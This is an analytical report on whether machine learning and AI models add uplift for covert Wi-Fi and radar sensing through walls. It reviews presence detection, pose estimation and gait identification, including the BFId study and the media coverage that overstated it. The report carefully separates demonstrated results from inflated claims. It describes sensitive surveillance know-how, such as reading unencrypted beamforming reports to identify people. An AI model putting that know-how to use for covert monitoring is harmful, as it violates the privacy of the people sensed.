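# Evaluating AI Uplift for Covert Ambient Sensing and Surveillance

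## What is device-free radio sensing, and what would count as AI uplift?

When a person walks across a room with ordinary Wi-Fi, their body changes the radio signals travelling between the router and the devices connected to it. Device-free radio sensing means inferring something about a person from such changes when the person carries no transmitter or tag. The inference may be as coarse as whether anyone is home or as fine as who is there. Because radio waves pass through many building materials, the equipment can sometimes be on the other side of a wall. Radar engineers were detecting people walking with hand-designed signal processing twenty years ago, while much of the recent work uses machine learning. How much machine learning improves the sensing is a separate question from how much a chatbot helps someone build such a system, and both answers depend on what the AI is compared with.

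A router's signal reaches a laptop by many routes at once. Part of it goes straight there, and the rest arrives slightly later after bouncing off walls, furniture and people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability*, a review of more than 200 papers, describe sensing as reading the changes that a body makes to these routes. The body reflects some of the signal along new routes and absorbs some of what would have passed through the space it occupies. At the receiver all the routes add together. Waves whose crests coincide reinforce each other, and waves that arrive crest on trough cancel. Wi-Fi wavelengths run from roughly 4 to 12 centimetres, so a step that lengthens one route by a few centimetres can turn a strong signal into a weak one. In symbols, the channel at frequency $f$ is

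$$H(f) = \sum_n a_n e^{-2\pi i f \tau_n}$$

where route $n$ has strength $a_n$ and delay $\tau_n$. A walking person alters some of the strengths and delays while the furniture's stay put. Wi-Fi sensing tries to work back from the changes in $H$ to the person.

### What the receiver records

Received signal strength (RSS) is one number for how strong a signal is on arrival, and ordinary software on a phone or laptop can read it. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, a study that tested Wi-Fi identification on 197 people, rate RSS as good enough to detect and locate people but too unstable for finer tasks. *Rethinking RSSI for WiFi Sensing* (2026) is more hopeful. Measuring only power throws away phase, which is the timing of the wave's crests, but some trace of the motion survives. If $S$ is the sum of the steady routes and $D$ the route off the moving body, the power is

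$$|S + D|^2 = |S|^2 + |D|^2 + 2|S||D|\cos\varphi$$

and the last term swings up and down as the person moves, because the angle $\varphi$ between the two parts depends on the length of the moving route. Experiments in the paper recovered walking paths from those swings after some smoothing, though the richer measurement, CSI, was consistently more accurate.

Channel state information (CSI) is a receiver's measurement of how much each frequency of a Wi-Fi signal weakened and shifted in phase on its way. Wi-Fi spreads a transmission over many narrow frequencies, and the receiver estimates $H(f)$ for each frequency and each pair of antennas, so one reading is a grid of numbers. *Deep Learning-Enhanced Human Sensing with Channel State Information* (Yue, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 56 frequencies in a 20-megahertz channel and describes CSI as sensitive enough to register breathing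 and hand gestures. Receivers compute CSI to correct transmission errors and don't normally report it. Few Wi-Fi chips can, according to *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026), and access usually requires modified drivers or firmware, so in practice CSI has been available mostly to researchers.

Beamforming feedback information (BFI) has no such barrier. It is a compressed, unencrypted report on the channel that Wi-Fi devices send to the access point, which uses it to aim its signal. BFI was introduced as an option in Wi-Fi 5. Todt and colleagues point out that anyone within range can receive the reports with ordinary equipment. BFI is sent less often than CSI and is less detailed, which should make it a worse source, but they suggest that the compression may also filter out noise.

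Unlike all of these, radar supplies a signal designed for measurement, and normally only its operator sees the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the target's distance, and its change in frequency gives the target's speed. A target moving at speed $v$ along the line of sight shifts the frequency of a signal of wavelength $\lambda$ by $2v/\lambda$. Parts of a target can also move separately from the whole. Chen, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Micro-Doppler effect in radar*, modelled the extra shifts that appear when parts of a moving target vibrate or rotate. A person's moving limbs add a pattern of small frequency shifts to the echo, called the micro-Doppler signature.

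Otero recorded such signatures at the entrance of an office building in *Application of a continuous wave radar for human gait recognition*. One walker's torso, moving at about 1.4 metres a second, produced a nearly steady shift of around 100 hertz, and the legs added a sawtooth pattern at about two swings a second. When the radar's output was played as sound, a listener learned to recognise a walking person after hearing it a few times.

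### What a wall does to the signal

Through-wall sensing is device-free sensing in which a wall stands between the person and the equipment. The wall reflects part of the signal and absorbs part. How much gets through varies enormously with the building's electrical properties and structure, according to *Effects of building materials and structures on radio-wave propagation* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In *Wideband Penetration Loss through Building Materials and Partitions*, Shakya, Ying and colleagues (2024) measured the loss at 6.75 gigahertz, a frequency inside the newest Wi-Fi band, with the signal meeting each barrier head-on. The first column below gives their results in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which each 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. The other two columns convert these results. A radar signal sent from outside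 has to cross the wall twice, once on the way in and once as an echo, whereas a signal that starts indoors crosses once.

| Barrier | Loss, one crossing | Power left after one crossing | Power left after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasterboard wall | 2.1 dB | 62% | 38% |
| Cinderblock wall | 13.4 dB | 1 part in 22 | 1 in 480 |
| Low-emissivity window | 29.7 dB | 1 in 930 | 1 in 870,000 |
| Low-emissivity glass wall | 33.7 dB | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 5.5 million |
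| Steel door | 43.2 dB | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 440 million |

Sensing "through a wall" can therefore be easy or very hard, depending on the material. Low-emissivity glass, which has a coating that keeps heat in, blocks far more of the signal than cinderblock does. Shakya and colleagues also cite measurements in the Danish city of Aalborg in which modern buildings weakened signals by 20 to 25 decibels more than old ones did. A sensing result through an office partition is weak evidence that the same method would work on a well-insulated house.

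Besides weakening the wave, the wall returns its own echo, which processing has to remove before the person's echo shows clearly. The wave also travels more slowly inside the wall, so a person behind it appears slightly farther away. *Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Recognition WITHOUT Using Neural Networks* (Gao, 2025) lists suppressing the wall's echo among the difficulties that pushed the field towards machine learning.

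### From presence to identity

Yue and colleagues sort the tasks of Wi-Fi sensing into detection, localisation and recognition. A finer ordering runs roughly from easy to hard:

| Inference | Question | What has to show in the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is anyone there? | Any change from an empty room |
| Counting | How many? | Several people's changes, told apart |
| Location | Where? | The direction or delay of the route off the body |
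| Activity | Doing what? | A pattern of motion over some seconds |
| Breathing | At what rate? | Chest movements of a few millimetres |
| Pose | How are the limbs placed? | Separate traces of separate body parts |
| Identity | Who? | Differences between people doing the same thing |

This order of difficulty is approximate, because published tests use different rooms, equipment and scoring, and a sleeping person's breathing may well be easier to read than the activity of someone moving about among other people. Still, counting people was harder than detecting presence when both were tested on a single system, *Wi-Vi*, an early through-wall device from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL). It was right every time when the room held nobody or one person. It was right 85% of the time with two people and 90% of the time with three, and every error mistook one of those two counts for the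 other.

Estimating pose from Wi-Fi requires training data from outside the radio signal. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* reports that the systems that recover body outlines from Wi-Fi were trained on annotations derived from camera images. Somebody therefore had to film people while the radio recorded them.

A closed-set identification system chooses which person on a fixed list is present, with no option of "someone else". It will therefore give a stranger the name of somebody on the list, and choosing correctly gets harder as the list gets longer.

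How difficult an inference is to make is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. *SoK*, a review by Sun, Chen and Gong of 169 papers on the privacy of wireless sensing, divides what an intruder could learn into location, living habits and behavioural biometrics such as gait or heart rate. A burglar needs to know only that the house is empty, which is the easiest inference. Frequent meals and trips to the bathroom may point to diabetes, and detecting that pattern requires a record of ordinary activity over time but no information about pose.

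### Why people may not notice

Device-free sensing does not depend on a phone, so the person being observed has nothing to leave at home or switch off. Unlike a camera, a router needs no light or lens. People generally recognize a camera when they see one, but nobody thinks of a router as a camera, according to Proton's *WiFi Can See You, No Camera Required* (2026). (Proton sells privacy software and has an interest in the subject, but the remark seems fair.) Radar also works at night and in poor weather and can penetrate clothing, which Otero listed as advantages over video.

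How hidden the equipment is depends on whether it transmits. Sun and colleagues distinguish an attacker who passively receives signals already in the room from one who must transmit because no suitable signal exists. A passive receiver adds no new transmission for anyone to detect, but it needs a signal source near the person and cannot be too far from that source. It records a stream of measurements, which is much less than a picture. The measurements mean nothing until some method turns them into a statement about a person, and a human observer cannot check them by looking.

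### Two kinds of uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools already available. Without a baseline, an impressive result shows only performance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio and compares a person who has the AI model with a person who lacks it but still has web search, documentation and other common tools. Almost any assistant would look dangerous if the comparison were with someone who had no tools.

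Usage is less consistent elsewhere, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects definitions that contradict one another. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, applied the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Developers' safety frameworks, which commit them to safeguards at given levels of model ability, can be vague about how much uplift triggers those safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that sets its limit at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" and notes that the framework does not define "material".

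In radio sensing, "uplift" could refer to two things. One is sensing uplift, which is what a learned model adds to a sensor compared with conventional signal processing. A learned model is a program fitted to example recordings, while conventional processing follows rules that an engineer worked out from the physics. The natural test is to run both methods on the same recordings, which radio engineers are equipped to do.

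For example, Gao tested how well through-wall radar could do without neural networks, the layered learned models behind most current AI. The task was to sort recordings into twelve classes: an empty scene and eleven activities such as walking, punching or sitting down. On measured data, Gao's method was right 52.9% of the time at best, while ten neural networks scored between 80.8% and 94.5%. Always answering "empty" would have scored 17.5%, so the older approach clearly extracted some information from the physics, and the networks added between 28 and 42 percentage points. That gap is not an exact measure of what machine learning adds, because a better conventional baseline would shrink it. Gao's method was one researcher's attempt, was sensitive to interference from the radar itself, and matched each recording against only 20 examples per activity.

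AI has much less room to improve the detection of presence. Otero's simple classifier used walking speed, stride length and the relative strength of the echoes from limbs and torso. It recognised walkers 88% of the time with no false alarms. Although the test was small and had no wall in the way, the result suggests that sensing uplift will be larger for the harder inferences.

Where the test takes place also matters. Domain shift is a difference between training and use, such as a new room, wall, person or device, that lowers a model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute it to variation in devices, bodies (including clothing) and indoor spaces, so a gain measured in the training room may not hold in another room.

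Assistance uplift is what a general-purpose AI model adds to a person's ability to build or run a system. The baseline is what that person could get working with a search engine, published papers and existing software. Testing it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, which is more a job for AI developers and government institutes than for radio laboratories. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A neural network might read activity through a wall with 94% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show whether a chatbot could help a beginner reproduce the network. Published networks also remain just as capable if a chatbot refuses every question about surveillance.

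The baseline for measuring AI uplift also changes as sensing products reach the market. Comcast has added motion detection to its home routers (Schneier, 2026, *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors*), and a customer who can turn it on in an app has little need for a chatbot's help to detect presence at home. Consumer products are further from offering pose estimation or identification, so an AI assistant could probably add more there.

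## What has machine learning added to sensing through walls?

Engineers could detect and count people behind a wall before anyone applied neural networks to the problem. *See through walls with WiFi!* (Adib and Katabi, 2013) introduced *Wi-Vi*, an MIT device that could usually determine whether a closed room held nobody, one person, two or three. The tests used eight volunteers, who moved about in furnished rooms behind the walls of two office buildings. Learned models have since turned radio signals into moving skeletons with a head, arms and legs. Some of that detail comes from the signal and some from what the model has learned about bodies, and the proportions differ greatly between radar and Wi-Fi.

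### What signal processing could do alone

The main obstacle was the wall's reflection. Adib and Katabi estimate that crossing a wall twice weakens a signal by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The wall's echo is therefore far stronger than the echo from anything behind it and overwhelms the receiver. Earlier radar systems separated the two echoes by their arrival times, which required about 2 gigahertz of bandwidth (the range of frequencies a signal covers) and an antenna array 2.4 metres long.

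Wi-Vi used a single 20-megahertz Wi-Fi channel. It first measured the reflections from everything that was standing still, then transmitted from two antennas so that those reflections cancelled at the receiver. Anything that moved afterwards upset the cancellation and showed up in the signal. To find the direction of a moving person, the device compared measurements taken at successive moments, whereas an ordinary radar would compare measurements from several antennas. A person had to walk about half a metre before the device could determine the direction precisely, and reflections from someone who kept still would largely cancel out, as they did for furniture.

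The device worked through hollow office walls, solid wooden doors and concrete up to 20 centimetres thick. Volunteers behind a wall could also send it short coded messages by gesture. It decoded every message from up to 5 metres away and three quarters of them at 8 metres, but detected nothing beyond 9 metres.

Adib, Hsu and colleagues (2015), in *Capturing the Human Figure Through a Wall*, went further with a radar that covered a much wider band. At wavelengths of several centimetres, the body reflects radio waves like a mirror, so a forearm returns an echo only when it faces the antennas. A single snapshot therefore shows only a few body parts. Their algorithm collected snapshots as a person walked towards the radar and combined the visible parts into a coarse figure.

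The system could identify through a wall which body part someone was moving, with 99% accuracy at 3 metres and 76% at 8 metres. It could also track a palm closely enough to trace letters written in the air. It could not track a complete skeleton, because each snapshot missed some body parts. It also needed a recording of the room before anyone entered, to subtract the walls and furniture, and it assumed the person began by walking towards it.

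### Labels and camera teachers

Learned models are usually trained on recordings labelled with the right answers. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This helps when the signal is too complex for anyone to write a rule by hand. Geng, Huang and De la Torre (2023), in *DensePose From WiFi*, point out that each measurement between a pair of Wi-Fi antennas summarises the entire scene. No part of the data corresponds to just the left arm, or even to just one of several people.

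Activity labels are easy to collect because an experimenter can ask someone to sit down, then record that they did. The neural networks that outperformed Gao's hand-designed method on through-wall radar learned from such labels.

Labels for pose are much harder, since nobody can look at a radio measurement and mark the elbow. A team at MIT got round this in 2018 by letting a camera supply the answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*, attached a web camera to a radar and recorded with both at once. An existing vision program, OpenPose, located 14 keypoints in each picture, such as the shoulders, knees and wrists. A second network then learned to produce the same keypoints from the radar signal alone. If $I$ is an image, $R$ the radar signal from the same moment, $T$ the vision program and $S$ the radio network, training looks for

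$$\min_S \sum_{(I,R)} L\big(T(I),\,S(R)\big)$$

where $L$ measures the disagreement between the two sets of keypoints. The vision program is called the teacher and the radio network the student. Once training is over the camera can go, because $S$ needs only $R$.

Using a camera to label the training data made large collections practical, because no human had to do it. The MIT team recorded more than 50 hours in 50 places around its campus, with hundreds of people going about their day. But the camera could only label people in its view, so all the training recordings showed people the camera could capture. The team still had to test whether the trained model could work through a wall.

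### Results from through-wall radar

For that test, Zhao and colleagues set up eight more cameras to record people hidden from the first camera. They used none of these recordings for training, and the visible test scenes also came from places absent from the training data. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds each person and places the keypoints close to their true positions. A loose match allows much larger keypoint errors than a strict one. The overall score is an average over ten levels of strictness.

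| System | Test | Overall | Loose match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | People in view | 62.4 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| Camera (OpenPose) | People in view | 68.8 | 77.8 | 72.6 |
| Radio | People behind a wall | 58.1 | 85.0 | 66.1 |
| Camera (OpenPose) | People behind a wall | No result | No result | No result |

The radio system scored only about four points lower overall when people were behind a wall. The team attributes this to the wall weakening the signal without changing its structure, so the network receives a fainter version of the signal it would get from a person in front of the wall. On loose matches, the radio system outscored OpenPose, the camera-based model it learned from, partly because OpenPose sometimes detected people in posters and reflections. OpenPose was more precise on strict matches.

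This is good evidence of sensing uplift, the gain from a learned model over conventional signal processing. The radar was similar to the one Adib and colleagues used three years earlier, when full skeletal tracking wasn't yet possible, so most of the change was in the processing. But the two systems never ran on the same recordings, so the comparison can't quantify the gain.

The network still had to deal with the mirror problem, and did so by combining the echoes from 3.3 seconds of movement, as the earlier hand-designed algorithm had combined snapshots. When the MIT team trained it on clips of only a fifth of a second, average precision in visible scenes fell from 62.4 to 30.8. The radio system was less accurate on small, fast-moving body parts, scoring 54.7 on ankles and 51.9 on wrists, compared with 75.5 on heads and 74.2 on hips. It also failed when a metal cabinet stood in the way or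 when people were too close together. No frame in the through-wall test contained more than three people.

This is a result about radar, not Wi-Fi, although the radar operates near Wi-Fi frequencies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Human Pose Estimation Based on Wireless Signals*, classify it as through-wall radar and treat Wi-Fi separately. They place millimetre-wave radar, which uses much higher frequencies, in a third group. Geng and colleagues cite one millimetre-wave system that located points on the body's surface to within 2.5 centimetres on average, but its waves do not penetrate objects. Its precision is therefore weak evidence of what someone could learn from the next room.

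### Pose from Wi-Fi

Geng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied camera teaching to Wi-Fi and mapped the body's surface rather than only its skeleton. Their network assigns points to 24 regions of that surface. It first converts the CSI, the receiver's measurement of how each frequency changed on its way from the transmitter, into something with the dimensions of an image, and then applies methods from computer vision. During training, the network receives the Wi-Fi signal from the moment of each photograph and learns to reproduce both the answers and the intermediate calculations of a teacher network trained on photographs. The task was to recover several people in a cluttered scene, where furniture or other people might hide part of someone's body. Papers on Wi-Fi pose often call this occlusion, so the term doesn't necessarily mean that a person was behind a wall.

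Dependence on cameras limits how much labelled data researchers can collect. *WiFi-JEPA* (2026) reviews four earlier Wi-Fi pose systems that learned from labels, and all four needed synchronised cameras or motion capture. Pretraining is meant to reduce that dependence. Researchers first train a network on unlabelled radio recordings, which are easy to collect, and then train it for the task on a labelled set.

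Chen and Guo (2025), in *Towards Robust and Realistic Human Pose Estimation via WiFi Signals*, hid parts of each recording and trained a network to reconstruct them and to treat neighbouring moments as similar. A second network then learned to turn the first network's output into skeletons. Pretraining the first network this way reduced the average error in a joint's position from 19.9 to 16.5 centimetres. The second network still needed pose labels for training. The dataset held only about 320,000 frames, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a far larger dataset would help.

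Many of these papers report the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), which is the share of predicted joints that land within a set fraction of the person's torso length from their true positions. For someone with a 50-centimetre torso, a joint counts as correct within 25 centimetres under PCK@50 and within 10 centimetres under PCK@20. A pose with 15 of 17 joints inside the 25-centimetre limit scores 88% on PCK@50, even though some of those joints may be visibly out of place, such as a wrist 20 centimetres from its true position.

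Two studies report errors in centimetres instead. *Interleaved Selective State Space Models for Efficient WiFi-Based 3D Multi-Person Pose Estimation* (Nguyen Duc and Wong, 2026) tested up to three people at once. *Human Walking Sensing and Pose Estimation in the 6 GHz Band* (Yin, Brambilla and Nicoli, 2026) used a research signal that resembles Wi-Fi.

| Study | People and place | Result | Real wall? |
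|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Guo, 14 daily activities | 40 people, 4 rooms | PCK@50 88.9%, PCK@20 59.4%, mean error 16.5 cm | No |
| Chen and Guo, all 27 activities | The same | PCK@50 86.5%, PCK@20 51.7%, mean error 17.9 cm | No |
| Nguyen Duc and Wong | 9 people | Mean error 7.7 cm for one person, 8.9 cm for two, 10.5 cm for three | No, simulated blocking only |
| Yin and colleagues | One walker at a time, a 3 m by 3 m area | Mean error 6.4 cm after alignment, about 50 cm before | No |

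These figures measure performance in familiar conditions. Chen and Guo's results come from a random split of the data, so the same people and rooms appear in training and testing, and scores fell sharply in a room that the network had not been trained on. The rows are also hard to compare because the datasets differ in their activities and equipment.

Nguyen Duc and Wong compared their model with an earlier one on the same dataset. Theirs cut the error for three people from 14.4 to 10.5 centimetres and was less than a twentieth of the size, which suggests that good results don't require a large network. Their slides list "through-wall capability" among the advantages of Wi-Fi, but the supporting test only simulated a blocked path. The error rose from 10 centimetres with a clear path to 25 with what they call full blocking and 63 in the most extreme case.

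That extreme case reduced the signal by 70% and added noise. Whether the 70% refers to the signal's height or its power, it leaves more signal than the one part in 22 that Shakya and colleagues measured after a single cinderblock wall. So the simulation gives reason to expect trouble behind a solid wall, but it can't show how much.

### How much of the skeleton is measured?

Bandwidth sets a limit on how finely a signal can separate things by distance. Two reflectors that are $\Delta r$ apart in depth return echoes $2\Delta r/c$ apart in time, where $c$ is the speed of light. A signal of bandwidth $B$ can separate echoes that arrive about $1/B$ apart. Setting the two equal gives the range resolution, which Adib and colleagues state as

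$$\Delta r = \frac{c}{2B}$$

For a 20-megahertz Wi-Fi channel this is $3\times10^8 / (2 \times 20\times10^6)$, or 7.5 metres.

| Signal | Bandwidth | Range resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Research signal used by Yin and colleagues | 16 MHz | 9.4 m |
| Basic Wi-Fi channel | 20 MHz | 7.5 m |
| Wide Wi-Fi channel | 160 MHz | 0.94 m |
| Radar used by Adib and colleagues | 1.78 GHz | 8.4 cm |

At 20 megahertz of bandwidth, the echoes from a person's head, hands and hips arrive as one combined signal, usually mixed with echoes from much of the room. Even at 160 megahertz, most of the body falls within one step of depth. The radar can separate an outstretched arm from a chest.

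The formula describes how far apart two reflectors must be for a system to distinguish them, but a system can detect movements far smaller than its range resolution, as Wi-Fi does when it detects breathing. Extra antennas and links, and measurements over time, also add information. Geng and colleagues put the accuracy of conventional Wi-Fi localisation at around half a metre, which is much better than 7.5 metres but still too coarse to locate an elbow.

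Many different poses can produce nearly the same measurements, so a network fills in the missing detail with what it learned in training about the poses people usually adopt. Knees bend one way, forearms have a fairly predictable length, and a walker's arms swing in time with the legs. A network that has learned these regularities can produce a convincing body even when the signal is vague.

Yin and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Their 6.4-centimetre error was measured after alignment, which shifts, turns and resizes the predicted skeleton to fit the true one as closely as possible. Without alignment, the predicted skeletons were about half a metre from the real person. The researchers conclude that the models mainly recovered where the joints were relative to each other. Since the recordings contain only walking, a standard walking skeleton might have scored fairly well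 too.

The radio still helped locate the walker. If the walker covered the area evenly, always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 1.15 metres, more than twice the error in the study.

Chen and Guo's figures support the same conclusion. Pretraining reduced their raw error by 3.3 centimetres but left the error after alignment at 10.1, so it improved where the network placed the body but hardly improved the body's shape. In an unfamiliar room the raw error doubled to 33 centimetres, yet the aligned error rose only to 10.5. If the network had been inferring the body's shape mainly from the signal, the shape should have become much less accurate too. On this dataset, a network seems to get an aligned error of roughly 10 centimetres by producing a plausible body, whether or not it can interpret the signal in that room.

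The case that the output is measured rather than inferred is stronger for radar than for Wi-Fi, but radar systems also fill in detail. The 2018 MIT radar resolved about 10 centimetres in depth and 15 degrees in angle. At a distance of 4 metres, 15 degrees spans about a metre, which is wider than most people. Accuracy fell sharply with shorter clips, which suggests that the network drew real information from movement over time. Its scores were also calculated without the kind of alignment that makes the Wi-Fi results look better.

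Hands are a useful check because they move more freely than hips and are harder to guess from the rest of the body. In Chen and Guo's main test, the average error was about 11 centimetres for hips and 36 for hands. On another dataset, recorded with three receivers instead of one, the hand error was about 17 centimetres. They credit the extra antennas and receivers, but that dataset also had fewer people and activities.

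A Wi-Fi system of this kind may therefore correctly show that someone is sitting down but misplace their hand by a foot. The skeleton it draws still looks complete and natural, and a viewer cannot tell from it which joints the radio located and which the network supplied.

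## Can radio signals alone identify a person?

A system can recognise a person from radio signals without producing an image of them. It needs only a feature of the signal that stays much the same each time that person walks past and differs for other people. A biometric is a trait of the body or behaviour that can identify someone, such as a fingerprint, a face or a way of walking (gait). Researchers in radio biometrics look for such traits in the way a body disturbs a signal. Most have used gait, but Todt and colleagues list others who recognised people from their lip movements or typing, or while they stood or sat.

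The best-known result comes from that same team, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. Their BFId study identified walkers with 99.5% accuracy from Wi-Fi devices' unencrypted BFI reports. The evidence for that figure is good, but the model was choosing among 161 known people, each recorded on a single visit, and had already trained on the same viewpoint. BFId did not test the harder task of picking one person out of the public passing a café.

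### The Karlsruhe experiment

In November 2024, 197 people took turns walking through a laboratory while Wi-Fi equipment recorded BFI and CSI at the same time. They came from a student panel and were 23 years old on average. Each person walked back and forth 20 times at a normal pace, which gave about 40 recordings per person. They then walked back and forth 10 times in each of four other conditions: with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile, and at a faster speed. Devices recorded from four viewpoints: one along the walking path, two across it at different heights, and one from the neighbouring room. Because of technical faults, BFI was usable for only 161 people and CSI for 170.

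The researchers wanted to know what an attacker with no knowledge of radio could do, so they used a standard neural network and barely cleaned up the signal. They trained the network on 80% of the normal walks and tested whether it could identify the walker in the other 20%.

| Test | BFI, 161 people | CSI, 170 people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Normal walks | 99.5% | 82.4% |
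| Normal walks, with only a fifth of them used for training | Over 90% | 28% |
| Trained on normal walks, tested with a backpack or crate | Still reliable | 50–60% |
| Trained on normal walks, tested at speed or through the turnstile | Still reliable, slightly lower | About 10% |
| Trained on the best viewpoint, tested on the other three | Under 5% | Under 5% |

The main BFI test covered roughly 1,260 walks, so 99.5% accuracy means about six mistakes. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the viewpoint in the neighbouring room, where the walker never crossed the direct path between the devices. It also barely fell when the team discarded many of the reports, which suggests that a less busy network could still reveal people's identities.

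People move differently when they hurry or carry a crate, but the network could still identify them from BFI even though it had trained only on normal walks. This is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because a network that had merely memorised the details of 32 similar walks per person should have done much worse.

The team had expected CSI to perform better. They suggest that, besides the filtering effect of compression, the exchange that produces BFI may capture more spatial detail. The choice of network probably matters too. On their recordings, an earlier method designed for CSI got better results from CSI than their simple network did, and BFI at best matched those results. The study shows that BFI is enough to identify people in these conditions and takes little expertise to use, but it is weaker evidence that BFI holds more information about identity than CSI does.

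### The empty-room control

An accuracy this high is suspicious because each participant came only once. A room changes slightly over the course of a day as someone moves a chair or the equipment warms up, so a network could score well by learning what the room was like during each appointment, without learning anything about the person in it.

To check whether the trained network relied on the state of the room, the researchers recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each participant came in and gave the network these recordings. If it did rely on the room, it should have named the person who had just left or the person about to enter. Given two guesses, it named one of them 2.34% of the time, close to the roughly 2.5% expected from two random guesses among 161 names.

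This rules out the simplest way the headline figure could have been misleading, but others remain. The network could still have relied on shoes and clothes, which leave no trace in a recording of an empty room. A network trained only on walks may also respond oddly to a recording with no walker, and a weak clue from the session could still have helped when someone was there.

Another large study shows why the check matters. *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) identified 154 people from CSI while they held still or made small movements in a small room. Its network was right 78.9% of the time from six seconds of signal and 84.9% from a minute. On the six-second recordings, 62% of its errors named the person with the next participant number up or down, compared with 1.3% expected if the errors had been random. Participant numbers don't affect radio waves, so the most likely explanation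 is that people with neighbouring numbers were recorded close together in time and the network had picked up something about the session. The researchers also mention similarity between participants as a possible explanation.

### A new viewpoint or another day

BFId failed most clearly when the viewpoint changed. A network trained on the view along the walking path, which had given the best average results, scored under 5% on each of the other three views. A network trained on the view across the path scored a little over 25% with BFI when tested on a device in the same place but higher up. Todt and colleagues had predicted this drop. The body disturbs different signal routes to each device, so a pattern that identifies someone from one position may not appear at another.

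Changing the walker's route can reduce accuracy similarly. In *XGait*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 19 people walking around a home. Identification from Wi-Fi was nearly perfect when training and test walks were drawn at random from the same paths. When one of their networks was tested on a path in the same home that it had not trained on, accuracy fell to 38.9%. Guessing would have given about 5%, so the signals still carried some identifying information. Both problems matter less where the devices stay in place and people have little choice of route, as in a corridor or a doorway.

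Less is known about how well identification holds up over time, which Todt and colleagues list as an open question. They also asked participants not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels, so that nothing would hide leg movement. They note that this may have made identification easier than in daily life. The restriction may also have made identification harder, because similar clothing leaves fewer differences between people.

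The same laboratory has since recorded 199 people with eight kinds of sensor, including both forms of Wi-Fi measurement, and brought about a third of them back for at least one further session (*MultiGait*; Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers report that existing identification methods generalise poorly from one session to another. They also argue that training and test recordings should come from different sessions, which the BFId recordings do not allow. Xu and colleagues re-recorded six people over a week in whatever clothes they were wearing. The Wi-Fi system still recognised them to some extent but did much worse than a system using sound, which the researchers attribute to the way different fabrics absorb and scatter radio waves. Six people are too few for firm conclusions, but the evidence so far suggests that BFI would score below 99.5% on people who came back another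 day.

BFId's participants also walked alone. Identifying several people at once is harder because their effects on the signal get mixed together. Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026) conclude in *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* that, on cheap sensors, measurement quality limits performance more than the choice of algorithm does. But with better equipment and only six people to choose from, Bhatia and colleagues correctly named everyone present in 95% of recordings, some with five people in them. They tested the network in the same rooms where they had trained it.

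### "Nearly 100%" in the news

The phrase "almost 100% accuracy" came from a university press release, KIT's *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025), which reported this result "independently of the perspective or their gait" in a study with 197 participants. The release opened with a person being identified as they pass a café. Dumé (2025), in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, repeated the claim about angle and gait in *Physics World*. TechRadar's *Your Wi-Fi router could identify you without a camera, phone, or permission* and New Atlas' *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy* covered the story again in August 2026.

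| What the coverage reported | What the experiment tested |
|---|---|
| Nearly 100% accuracy across 197 people | 99.5% across the 161 people with usable BFI |
| The viewing angle makes no difference | Every angle worked after training on that angle, and under 5% was typical otherwise |
| The way people walk makes no difference | Largely true for BFI, less so for CSI |
| Wi-Fi creates images of people, much as a camera does | The network chose a name from a list and drew nothing |
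| More reliable than a camera (New Atlas) | The study made no comparison with cameras |
| Someone passing a café could be identified | Volunteers walked a set path in a laboratory |

The statement about angle is the most misleading, because readers would naturally take it to mean a system could learn to recognise someone in one place and then spot them from anywhere.

Some of the coverage was careful. TechRadar mentioned the controlled conditions, and New Atlas explained that the system first needs reference recordings of each person. KIT's release quoted one of the researchers, Felix Morsbach, as saying that spies and criminals have easier methods, such as getting into security cameras or video doorbells. But the headline figure has circulated for longer than the qualifications. *Even With Your Phone Turned Off, WiFi Can Still Identify You* (Könemann, 2026), a reprint of KIT's text, claimed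 "near-perfect accuracy" at the end of November 2026, two months after the same laboratory had reported poor results across sessions.

### Earlier studies

BFId's most important advance may be the number of people it was tested on. Todt and colleagues tabulate 24 earlier systems that identified people from CSI. Half were tested on 14 people or fewer, and only one, CrossSense (2018), was tested on more than 50. None of the systems that claimed over 90% accuracy had to tell apart more than 50 people. The table below lists four of the 24 systems, FreeSense (2016), WifiU (2016), CrossSense and LW-WiID (2021), along with the two largest recent studies.

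| System | People | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSense | 6 | 88.9% | 16.7% |
| WifiU | 50 | 79.3% | 2% |
| LW-WiID | 50 | 99.7% | 2% |
| CrossSense | 100 | 80% | 1% |
| ARGUS, one minute of signal | 154 | 84.9% | 0.6% |
| BFId with CSI | 170 | 82.4% | 0.6% |
| BFId with BFI | 161 | 99.5% | 0.6% |

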